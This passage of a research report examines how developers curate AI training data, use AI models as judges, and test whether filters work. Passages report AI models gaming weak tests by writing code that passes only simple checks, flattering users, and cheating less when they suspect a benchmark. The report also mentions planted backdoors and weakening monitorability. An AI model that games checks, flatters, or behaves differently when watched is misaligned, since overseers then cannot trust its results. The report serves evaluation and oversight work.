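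Writing clearer scoring guides costs less than hiring experts. A guide can require separate scores for accuracy and warmth, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a false claim unless the developer decides that it should. Sharma and colleagues found some support for changing the instructions when they put a user's request for truthful answers before the text that a reward model was scoring. Picking the highest-scoring answers then gave more truthful results than using the same model without the request. The model had evidently learned something about truthfulness in training that its usual scores didn't fully reflect.

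A guide can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose guide emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a guide that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause this, and guides based on randomly chosen values increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Guides like Project Lily's could still have this problem, because "appropriately warm" leaves raters to decide how much warmth is appropriate when the user is wrong.

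The developer can also correct the reward afterwards. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's mistake. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the reward advantage and keep flattery at 10%. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and training may teach the chatbot to exploit the detector's errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead suggest checking how raters respond to true, false and disputed claims, then rebalancing the ratings data.

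For some tasks, developers can use software instead of asking for a person's opinion. Software can check the answer to a sum or run a program against tests, which removes the reward for merely sounding right. But the tests have to be thorough. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model received a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

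Most conversations also have no answer that software can check, and good behaviour on checkable tasks may not carry over to them. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a final stage of training on checkable tasks. During that stage, the share of the time one of them sided with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The researchers didn't establish why, but training on correct answers didn't stop the model from telling people what they wanted to hear about politics and philosophy.

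Software can help raters find mistakes by looking up evidence. In experiments described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters used an AI assistant to check factual claims about which the AI was less confident. On these claims, the AI alone was less accurate than the raters, so its verdicts could mislead them, but its search results and verified quotations might still save them work. A tool that shows a rater the relevant passage is probably safer than one that labels the claim true or false, because the rater can see when the passage doesn't support the claim.

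## Can AI models do the judging instead of people?

Raters who use a tool to look up evidence still make the judgement themselves. Developers also use models to make the judgement, as Microsoft did when it had GPT-4o label three million web pages. How much people still decide depends on how the developer uses the model.

### Three ways to use a model as a judge

The oldest way to automate the judging is to train a classifier to copy human labels. People choose the categories and the threshold, and they have to label new examples if the rules change.

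A language model can instead read a written policy alongside each case and decide whether the case breaks it, so the developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, nuanced subjects and risks with too few labelled examples. People still write the policy and decide what to do with text that breaks it. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

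Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles to train a chatbot. The chatbot drafts answers, criticises them against a principle and rewrites them, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices are used to train a reward model in place of human ratings. People choose the principles, and in Anthropic's original version they also rated answers for helpfulness.

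A vague principle leaves a lot for the model to decide. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites one that asks for answers to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Spelling out what this requires would mean choosing between rival ideas of freedom and equality. If nobody makes that choice, the model will apply whichever interpretation it learned in training.

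AI ratings can also turn a slight bias into a strong one. Under the RLHF formula, a flattering answer that 60% of people prefer earns a reward advantage of 0.41. A model with a slight bias towards flattery might choose that answer in 99 comparisons out of 100, which would raise the advantage to 4.6. Developers can reduce this effect by recording the probability the model assigns to each answer, instead of only which one it picks.

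### How accurate is a policy-following model?

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of policy-following models that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

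These scores look worse than they are, because one wrong label spoils the whole answer. A model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public test sets, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so human labelling may be worth the cost for complex risks. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from NVIDIA that averaged an F1 of 85% on two tests of custom policies. Having the model write out its reasoning did not raise the average.

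Ordinary text, where little is harmful, is harder for models to moderate. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. All the models in this table except Llama Guard used Bluesky's policy.

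| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 4, using its own categories | 9% | 42% | 14% |

Gemini 3.5 caught far more unsafe posts than Bluesky's mix of software and human moderators, but 45% of its flags were wrong. There were fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so the estimates of the share each system caught are rough. Llama Guard, a guardrail trained on a fixed set of categories, flagged 15% of harmless posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. Giving it Bluesky's policy cut that to 4%.

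When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to each label's short definition, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. A developer who replaces raters with a model therefore has more reason to write the rules carefully.

### Do AI judges agree with one another?

Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each pair disagreed on 10–20% of the answers. The models were GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small Qwen models, so current models may agree more. BeaverTails also has no detailed labelling guidelines, which allows different interpretations of "safe".

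Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, found somewhat closer agreement among stronger judges. GPT-5 matched GPT-4o's safety labels on 91% of answers on average, compared with 92% for Claude Opus and 84% for Llama Guard 3.

Agreement between models can be misleading, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth

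*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. Safety labels may produce a different correlation, but a developer can't assume that models from different companies make independent mistakes.

### Do people agree with AI judges?

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI labels with human ones across 13 language settings. The team built a test set of requests and chatbot answers, each paired with a safety rule drawn from AI laws and official guidelines. Five leading models judged whether each item broke its rule, and they kept only items on which at least four models agreed. Ten people then judged each item in a sample of 1,040. The table shows how often their individual judgements matched the AI labels, and how well the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard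 model did on the full test set.

| Type of item | Human judgements matching the AI label | Model's recall | Model's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% | 94% | 27% |
| Requests reworded to sound professional | 82.8% | 72% | 0% |
| Requests with text added to fool a guardrail | 82.8% | 43% | All items unsafe |
| Borderline answers | 72.6% | 44% | 0% |

The majority of the ten people matched the AI label on 82.7% of the borderline answers, with ties counted as mismatches. If people had departed from the AI labels at random and independently, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. So on some answers, many people probably shared a judgment that differed from the AI label. This doesn't show whether the people or the labels were right, because the raters needed no expertise, the rules came from legal texts, and the team had written the answers to be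 hard to classify.

In a smaller check, Hashemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 152 of GPT-4o's verdicts, half "safe" and half "unsafe". Three of the researchers judged every answer. They changed "unsafe" to "safe" in 27 of 228 judgements (about 12%) and "safe" to "unsafe" in 4 of 228 (about 2%). Individual researchers overturned between 7% and 20% of the "unsafe" verdicts, so the average depends heavily on who was judging.

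Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is stricter than people, but there is reason to doubt that it errs on the side of caution overall. It labelled 91% of their best model's answers safe, so even a small error rate among those verdicts matters. In 1,000 such answers, people would change about 16 verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" and 11 from "unsafe" to "safe". This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four changes.

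### Consistency, cost and disturbing material

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same policy to every page. In the Bluesky tests, models kept 95–96% of their verdicts when the researchers changed how much of the policy the models were given. But a model can also repeat the same mistake on every similar page. Suppose three raters in ten would delete the museum's chapter on segregation because it quotes a slur. If many raters share the work, about 70% of similar pages survive, whereas a single model that makes the same mistake as those three deletes all of them.

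AI judging is also cheaper. Running Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 Bluesky posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. A person judging one post a minute would cost 20 cents a post at $12 an hour, the rate Zhao and colleagues paid their raters. But at 1.2 cents each, judging the 97 billion documents Reflection AI had after deleting exact copies would cost about $1.2 billion, so the company had its strong model label only a sample.

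OpenAI faces the same problem when moderating live content, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal reasoning model reads. If the small classifier catches 90% of harmful content and the reasoning model catches 90% of the harmful content it receives, the system catches only 81%. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent OpenAI launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

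The strongest argument for replacing people may be that it would reduce how much disturbing material they have to read, such as the abuse that Kenyan contractors labelled for OpenAI. But the remaining work could be more distressing per hour. Someone reading random Bluesky posts would see about 27 unsafe posts in every thousand, while someone checking only the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged would see about 550. Reviewers may therefore need shorter shifts and the right to skip material, as Hashemzadeh and colleagues allowed in their own check.

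### Who judges the most advanced model?

Developers often train small filters and guardrails on the output of much more capable models. NVIDIA's staff labelled images and text for Nemotron, which has 4 billion parameters, but a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters supplied examples of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues trained guardrails on labels from five leading models, and also trained the larger one on explanations by GPT-5. A company training the world's most advanced model has no stronger model to use in this way.

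An earlier model may be good enough to filter web pages, because an old forum post doesn't get harder to judge as chatbots improve. It may be less suited to rating a new chatbot's answers, which become harder to judge with each improvement. For example, it may lack the knowledge to notice a subtle error in advanced biology. The new model could judge its own answers, but it would probably miss mistakes that come from gaps in its knowledge.

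Specialised training can partly make up for a judge's lower general ability. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model slightly outscored GPT-5 at applying several policies, and some of Rathi and Radford's token classifiers were more accurate than the weaker classifier whose labels they were trained on. Both tasks involved recognising kinds of text that people could already label, so neither result shows that a weaker judge can find errors in work it doesn't understand.

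### What should people still do?

The evidence supports having models read most of the text and apply the rules to clear cases, while people write the rules, settle borderline cases and check samples.

Models can also help write the rules. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a system that researched and drafted moderation policies raised the average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 with one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 with another. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 extract rules from legal documents, and legal professionals rated the results 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy. But the researchers chose which documents to use, and even if a model can summarise a law, developers still have to decide whether to adopt that law's values.

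To handle borderline cases, a developer could have people review the texts on which two models disagree. Majumdar and colleagues did something similar when two of them independently reviewed the posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 labeled differently. The two reviewers barely agreed on which model had made the better decision (kappa of 0.27). When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, the reviewers agreed only 40% of the time. Another opinion may therefore not settle such a case, which needs someone with the authority to make a ruling.

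Software can help that person see why raters disagree. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules to each rater's past labels in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations. The rules used features such as whether the chatbot had refused a request. Some raters had marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Clearer instructions could prevent this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The guidelines didn't cover that response, so the people responsible for them would have to decide whether it was acceptable.

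People also need to check some of the cases where most or all of the models agree, including text that none of them flagged. Zhao and colleagues kept only items on which at least four of the five models agreed. Even so, for about 45 of the 260 borderline answers that people checked, a majority rejected the models' label or the vote was evenly split.

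## What test would show that curation works?

Reviewing samples by hand can show whether a filter makes the decisions people want, but a developer also needs other tests to find out whether those decisions improve the finished model. The table lists four stages, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Stage | What the developer does | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has people judge samples of kept and removed text | Whether removing the text changes the model |
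| 2 | Trains matching models with and without the filter | Whether the difference lasts |
| 3 | Tries to undo the difference | Whether it matters to real users |
| 4 | Follows the models in real use | What happens to copies that people download |

### Judging a sample of pages

The developer draws random pages from the kept and the removed text, shuffles them together and gives each page to several raters. The raters shouldn't know whether a page was kept or removed, because someone who knows that a filter removed it may look for a reason to justify the removal. Where careful raters still disagree, the developer should report how their ratings split.

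Suppose the raters read 4,000 kept pages and find nothing bad. If a share *p* of the corpus is bad, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^4,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.075%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. In general,

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of pages in a clean sample

In a corpus of a billion pages, 0.075% is 750,000 pages. That many spam pages might be tolerable, but 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. To show that fewer than 250 bad pages remain, raters would have to read about 12 million pages without finding one. At a minute a page, this would take 100 person-years of work, or 300 if three raters read every page.

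Raters' mistakes also affect the result. If they miss one bad page in five, finding none in a sample of 4,000 only rules out rates above 0.094%. Wrong flags are a bigger problem when bad pages are rare. A rater who wrongly flags 1% of good pages would report about 40 bad pages in a sample that contains none. Requiring two of three such raters to agree would reduce that to about one, provided their mistakes are independent.

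The removed pages show what the filter costs. When bad pages are rare,

share of good pages lost ≈ share of corpus removed × share of removed pages that are good

If a filter removes 1% of the corpus and raters judge 400 of 1,000 removed pages to be good, it has removed about 0.4% of the good pages. But a random sample of removed pages contains very few from small groups. According to figures from Dodge and colleagues, the C4 word list removed 42% of documents in African American English, yet these made up only about six in every 1,000 documents it removed. The developer therefore needs a separate sample for each group. A sample of 400 removed pages from a group gives the share of good ones to within about 5 percentage points.

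### Sampling near the threshold

Bad pages that survive a filter often score just below its threshold, so sampling pages near the threshold more heavily finds more mistakes for the same effort. Suppose 10 million of the billion kept pages score near the threshold and 990 million score well below it. Raters read 2,000 pages from each group and find 100 bad ones in the first and none in the second. The first group contains about 500,000 bad pages. The second could still contain up to 1.5 million, because a clean sample of 2,000 only rules out rates above 0.15%.

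A plain random sample of 4,000 would have included about 40 pages near the threshold, two of them bad. The weighted sample gives the developer 50 times as many examples for improving the filter. However, it is poor at finding bad text that the filter confidently scores as safe, and a competent attacker would try to make planted pages score that way.

Curators can look for a filter's blind spots by adding known bad pages to the corpus before filtering and removing any that remain before training. If the filter catches 285 of 300, its recall for that kind of page is about 95%. This works only for kinds of bad text that somebody thought to include.

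A second filter, built differently, can help estimate how many bad pages both filters miss. Suppose the first catches 900 bad pages, the second catches 800, and 720 are on both lists. The second filter caught 80% of the pages the first one caught. If it also catches 80% of all bad pages, there are 1,000 in total. The two filters caught 980 between them, so 20 escaped both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. If the two filters share a weakness, though, they will tend to miss the same pages, and the estimate will be too low.

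### Training matching models

To show that removing the pages helped, the developer has to train models that differ only in the filter. Even a perfect result on these samples wouldn't show that.

Removing text leaves a gap in the training data, so keeping everything else equal takes some care. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of their filtered text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. In one filtered model's final stage of pretraining, they also replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text similar. Otherwise, a filtered model might do worse at biology because it had trained on less scientific text. A developer could also train a third set of models with the same number of pages removed at random. If those models change as much as the filtered ones, the choice of pages made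 no difference.

The unfiltered model also has to score well enough for filtering to lower its score noticeably. Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on medical exams to show whether filtering worked. Even the largest model did poorly until the researchers switched to a more educational corpus.

Two models trained on the same text will score slightly differently by chance, so a single pair can mislead. If *s* is the standard deviation between identical runs and *n* is the number of runs of each kind, then

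uncertainty in the difference ≈ 2 × *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single models is uncertain by about 2.8 points, and eight runs of each kind reduce this to one point. The 2.9-point fall that Chen and colleagues measured would barely exceed the uncertainty for a single pair. Few developers can afford 16 runs of a large model, so they would have to use small ones, which leaves some doubt about whether the result holds at full size.

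Testing several thresholds is also worthwhile. Rathi and Radford trained models on text after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens, so they could compare two kinds of filter when both did the same damage to the models' knowledge of biology. A comparison at one threshold might only have shown that one filter was stricter.

The developer should report harm, general ability, over-refusal and effects on different groups together, because a model can get a perfect score for harm by refusing everything. Checking many groups makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will wrongly appear worse off. Cutting the chance for each comparison to 0.25% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but detecting a real effect then takes more test questions or more runs.

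### Trying to undo the result

Post-training can erase a difference between two pretrained models. Giving both models identical post-training isolates the effect of the filter, but in practice developers adapt post-training to each model. They might give a filtered model extra practice at refusing. Comparing the best version of each model is therefore also useful.

For open-weight models, the developer should also retrain the filtered model on the removed material and record how much text it needs to match an unfiltered one. The smallest amount that works is only an upper limit on what it takes to undo the filter, because somebody may later find a method that needs less.

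The developer should also test the model with prompts that supply the missing information, including some tasks that require combining several documents. The developer should then repeat the test on the retrained model, because retraining combined with supplying the information in prompts defeated every safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tested.

### Following real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits that stress-test a model. None of these isolates the effect of a filter. A company could do so by randomly assigning users to a filtered or an unfiltered model with the same guardrails.

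The test requires many conversations when serious harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a seriously harmful answer and the filter halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 4.7 million conversations with each model. People can't read that many, so an AI monitor would have to search them. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in a thousand, reviewers would have to find about 47 real cases from the unfiltered model among 4,700 false alarms.

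The monitor must also detect harmful behavior equally well in both models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced model review another's actions and written reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A fall in recorded harm might therefore mean that a model's harmful behavior has become harder to detect.

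### Questions with shortcuts

A model can answer a multiple-choice question without the knowledge the question is supposed to test, perhaps because the right option is the longest or the only plausible one. Correct answers of this kind make a filtered model look more knowledgeable than it is, so the filter seems to have failed.

O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the public biology test. The first drops questions that a model can answer by shortcuts. The second scores each answer separately and uses only questions that still make sense without the options. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the public test, but about 7 points lower on the first corrected version and 14 points lower on the second. Some of the drop may have occurred because the discarded questions were easier in other ways.

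The choice of test greatly affects how well the filter seems to work. The strong filter removed 42% of the model's advantage over guessing on the first corrected version of the test, and all of it on the second. A developer can easily check for shortcuts by showing a model the four options without the question. If the model picks the right one clearly more than 25% of the time, the options contain clues to the answer.

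### Graders that repeat the filter's mistakes

If the same software filters the corpus and tests the result, the test will miss whatever the filter missed. Suppose 10 of every 100 pages are bad, and a classifier removes eight of them and no good ones. Two of the remaining 92 pages, or 2.2%, are still bad, but the same classifier would flag neither.

The overlap can be less obvious. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove stray documents from their test sets, then removed stray words with the same labelling method that had produced their filter's training labels. Medical terms that this method fails to recognise may stay in the training text and be missing from the test.

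The researchers partly avoided this by also using medical entrance and licensing exams, whose questions don't depend on the researchers' labels. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade answers to everyday health questions. It scored the token-filtered models about four times lower for coherence and relevance, and ten times lower for correctness. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the grader alone.

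When AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating, it tested the monitor on cases people had found by hand, and reported its results as lower bounds. The share of known cases a monitor catches can be used to make a rough estimate of the true total. If a monitor flags 30 real cases and catches 60% of the known ones, the total is probably closer to 50. It could be higher, since people may also have missed the cases that are hardest to spot.

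### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises that someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

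The post calls these results very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. On a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice concluded that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. A developer who looked only at the tempting tasks would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

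Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In both, an agent working on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for.

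Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This may be consistent with the Fable result, because a line about measuring "behaviour" hints at what the testers are looking for.

This could distort a comparison between matched models. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used removed most discussion of AI from the corpus, probably including much of the text about how researchers test AI. A model trained on the rest might behave differently in a test only because it is worse at recognising tests. The developer could run each scenario with no stated purpose, with the true purpose stated, and with a false purpose stated. If the filter helps only when the model can guess the purpose, it probably won't help much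 in real use.

### What China's standard can detect

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025) sets China's official pass marks for training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

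The standard took effect in November 2025. Developers must filter all their training data. They must also sample each source, such as a website or dataset, before and after collecting its data, and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". An appendix, marked as for reference, gives sample sizes and pass marks.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
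| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions for people and 1,000 for software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

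With 4,000 items and a pass mark of 96%, a corpus passes if people find no more than 160 bad items. The chance of passing depends on what share of the corpus is actually bad.

| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

The check is good at rejecting a corpus that is 5% bad, but almost always passes one that is 3% bad, which could mean 30 million bad pages in a billion. By Microsoft's count of toxic pages, C4 would pass easily, and even the unfiltered Common Crawl sample would pass about four times in ten. The comparison is rough because the Chinese categories differ from Microsoft's. They include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also harming the national image and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.

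The standard doesn't limit how often a developer can draw a new sample. With ten attempts, a corpus that is 4.5% bad has about an even chance of passing at least once. The check is also very unlikely to find planted text. If 250 pages in a billion are planted, a sample of 4,000 has about one chance in a thousand of including any of them. The standard separately requires regular checks for backdoors but gives no sample size or pass mark for them.

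Running the software check on a tenth of a billion pages covers 100 million pages, so sampling error hardly matters. The check's reliability depends on how accurate the software is, and developers are free to use the same classifier that filtered the corpus.

The limit on over-refusal is useful, but it applies only to the average refusal rate across all subjects. The set of questions that a model should answer must contain at least 500, with at least 20 on each of several subjects, including ethnicity, gender and health. A model that refused all 20 questions on one subject and answered the other 480 would refuse only 4% overall. It would pass a test on a random sample of 300 of these questions about 95% of the time.

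The standard doesn't require any check of the text that a filter removes, so a developer could throw away half the good pages in its corpus and still pass every test of its training data. CSET also questions how far the stricter rules can be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies are competing and releasing models.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's summary of training content doesn't require filters to meet any such pass mark. Companies must give a general description of their filtering, but they needn't include a sample or an error rate. The European Commission also excludes methods of selecting data to make a model more capable, so companies don't have to describe their quality filters in the summary.

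A reader couldn't work out the missing rates from the rest of the summary, because companies report the size of their text data only in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as including "details about the removal of illegal content", but the summary gives only one general description of this.

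The Commission's AI Office can check whether a company filled in the template correctly and, if it didn't, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that describes its filter properly doesn't risk a fine under this rule, even if the filter works badly.

Outside researchers face the same limit. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) introduces 242 measures for grading the summaries, but only 17 concern the part that covers filtering and copyright. Those 17 can show whether a description is clear and complete, but a clear description of a bad filter would still score well.

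### A specimen protocol

The protocol below is for a hypothetical filter that should remove pages promoting hatred from a corpus of a billion pages but keep pages like the museum's chapter on segregation. Other people could reasonably choose different limits, but the developer has to publish the chosen limits before seeing any results.

| Stage | What to measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hateful pages among 20,000 random kept pages, with three raters for each | 0.1% |
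| 1 | Good pages lost, from 2,000 random removed pages plus 400 from each group | 0.5% overall and 1% for any group |
| 2 | Hateful text written by eight filtered models, compared with eight unfiltered ones | At least 30% less |
| 2 | General ability, recognition of hate, and over-refusal overall and by group | None more than 2 points worse |
| 3 | Share of the reduction in hateful text that remains after identical post-training | At least half |
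| 3 | Hateful examples needed to make the filtered model as hateful as the unfiltered one | At least 10,000 |
| 3 | How often the filtered model imitates a hateful leaflet supplied in the prompt | At most 2 points more than the unfiltered one |
| 4 | Hateful answers in 5 million conversations with each model, assigned at random | Fewer with the filter |

The filter passes a row if the developer can be 95% confident that the true figure is within the limit, and fails if the developer can be 95% confident that it is not. In the first row, the limit corresponds to 20 hateful pages in the sample. The filter passes with 12 or fewer and fails with 29 or more. If the count is in between, the developer draws one more sample, of a size fixed beforehand, so that they can't keep sampling until the filter passes.

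The limit of 0.1% is strict, since Microsoft's audit classed 0.3% of C4 as promoting hate or violence. But the check is feasible, because at a minute a page three raters would need about 1,000 hours in total, or half a working year for one person.

An outside body should write the test questions and keep them from the developer until the models are finished. Any AI grader should come from a different developer than the filter's classifier, and people should check a sample of the answers it graded, including some it passed. The developer should publish every result.

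If the filter passes the first stage but fails the second, it removes the right pages without improving the model, and the developer should restore them unless there is another reason to leave them out, such as the law. If only the row on hateful examples fails, the filter may still be useful for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, but the developer shouldn't present it as protection for an open-weight model. The filter fails if any group exceeds its limit, regardless of the averages.
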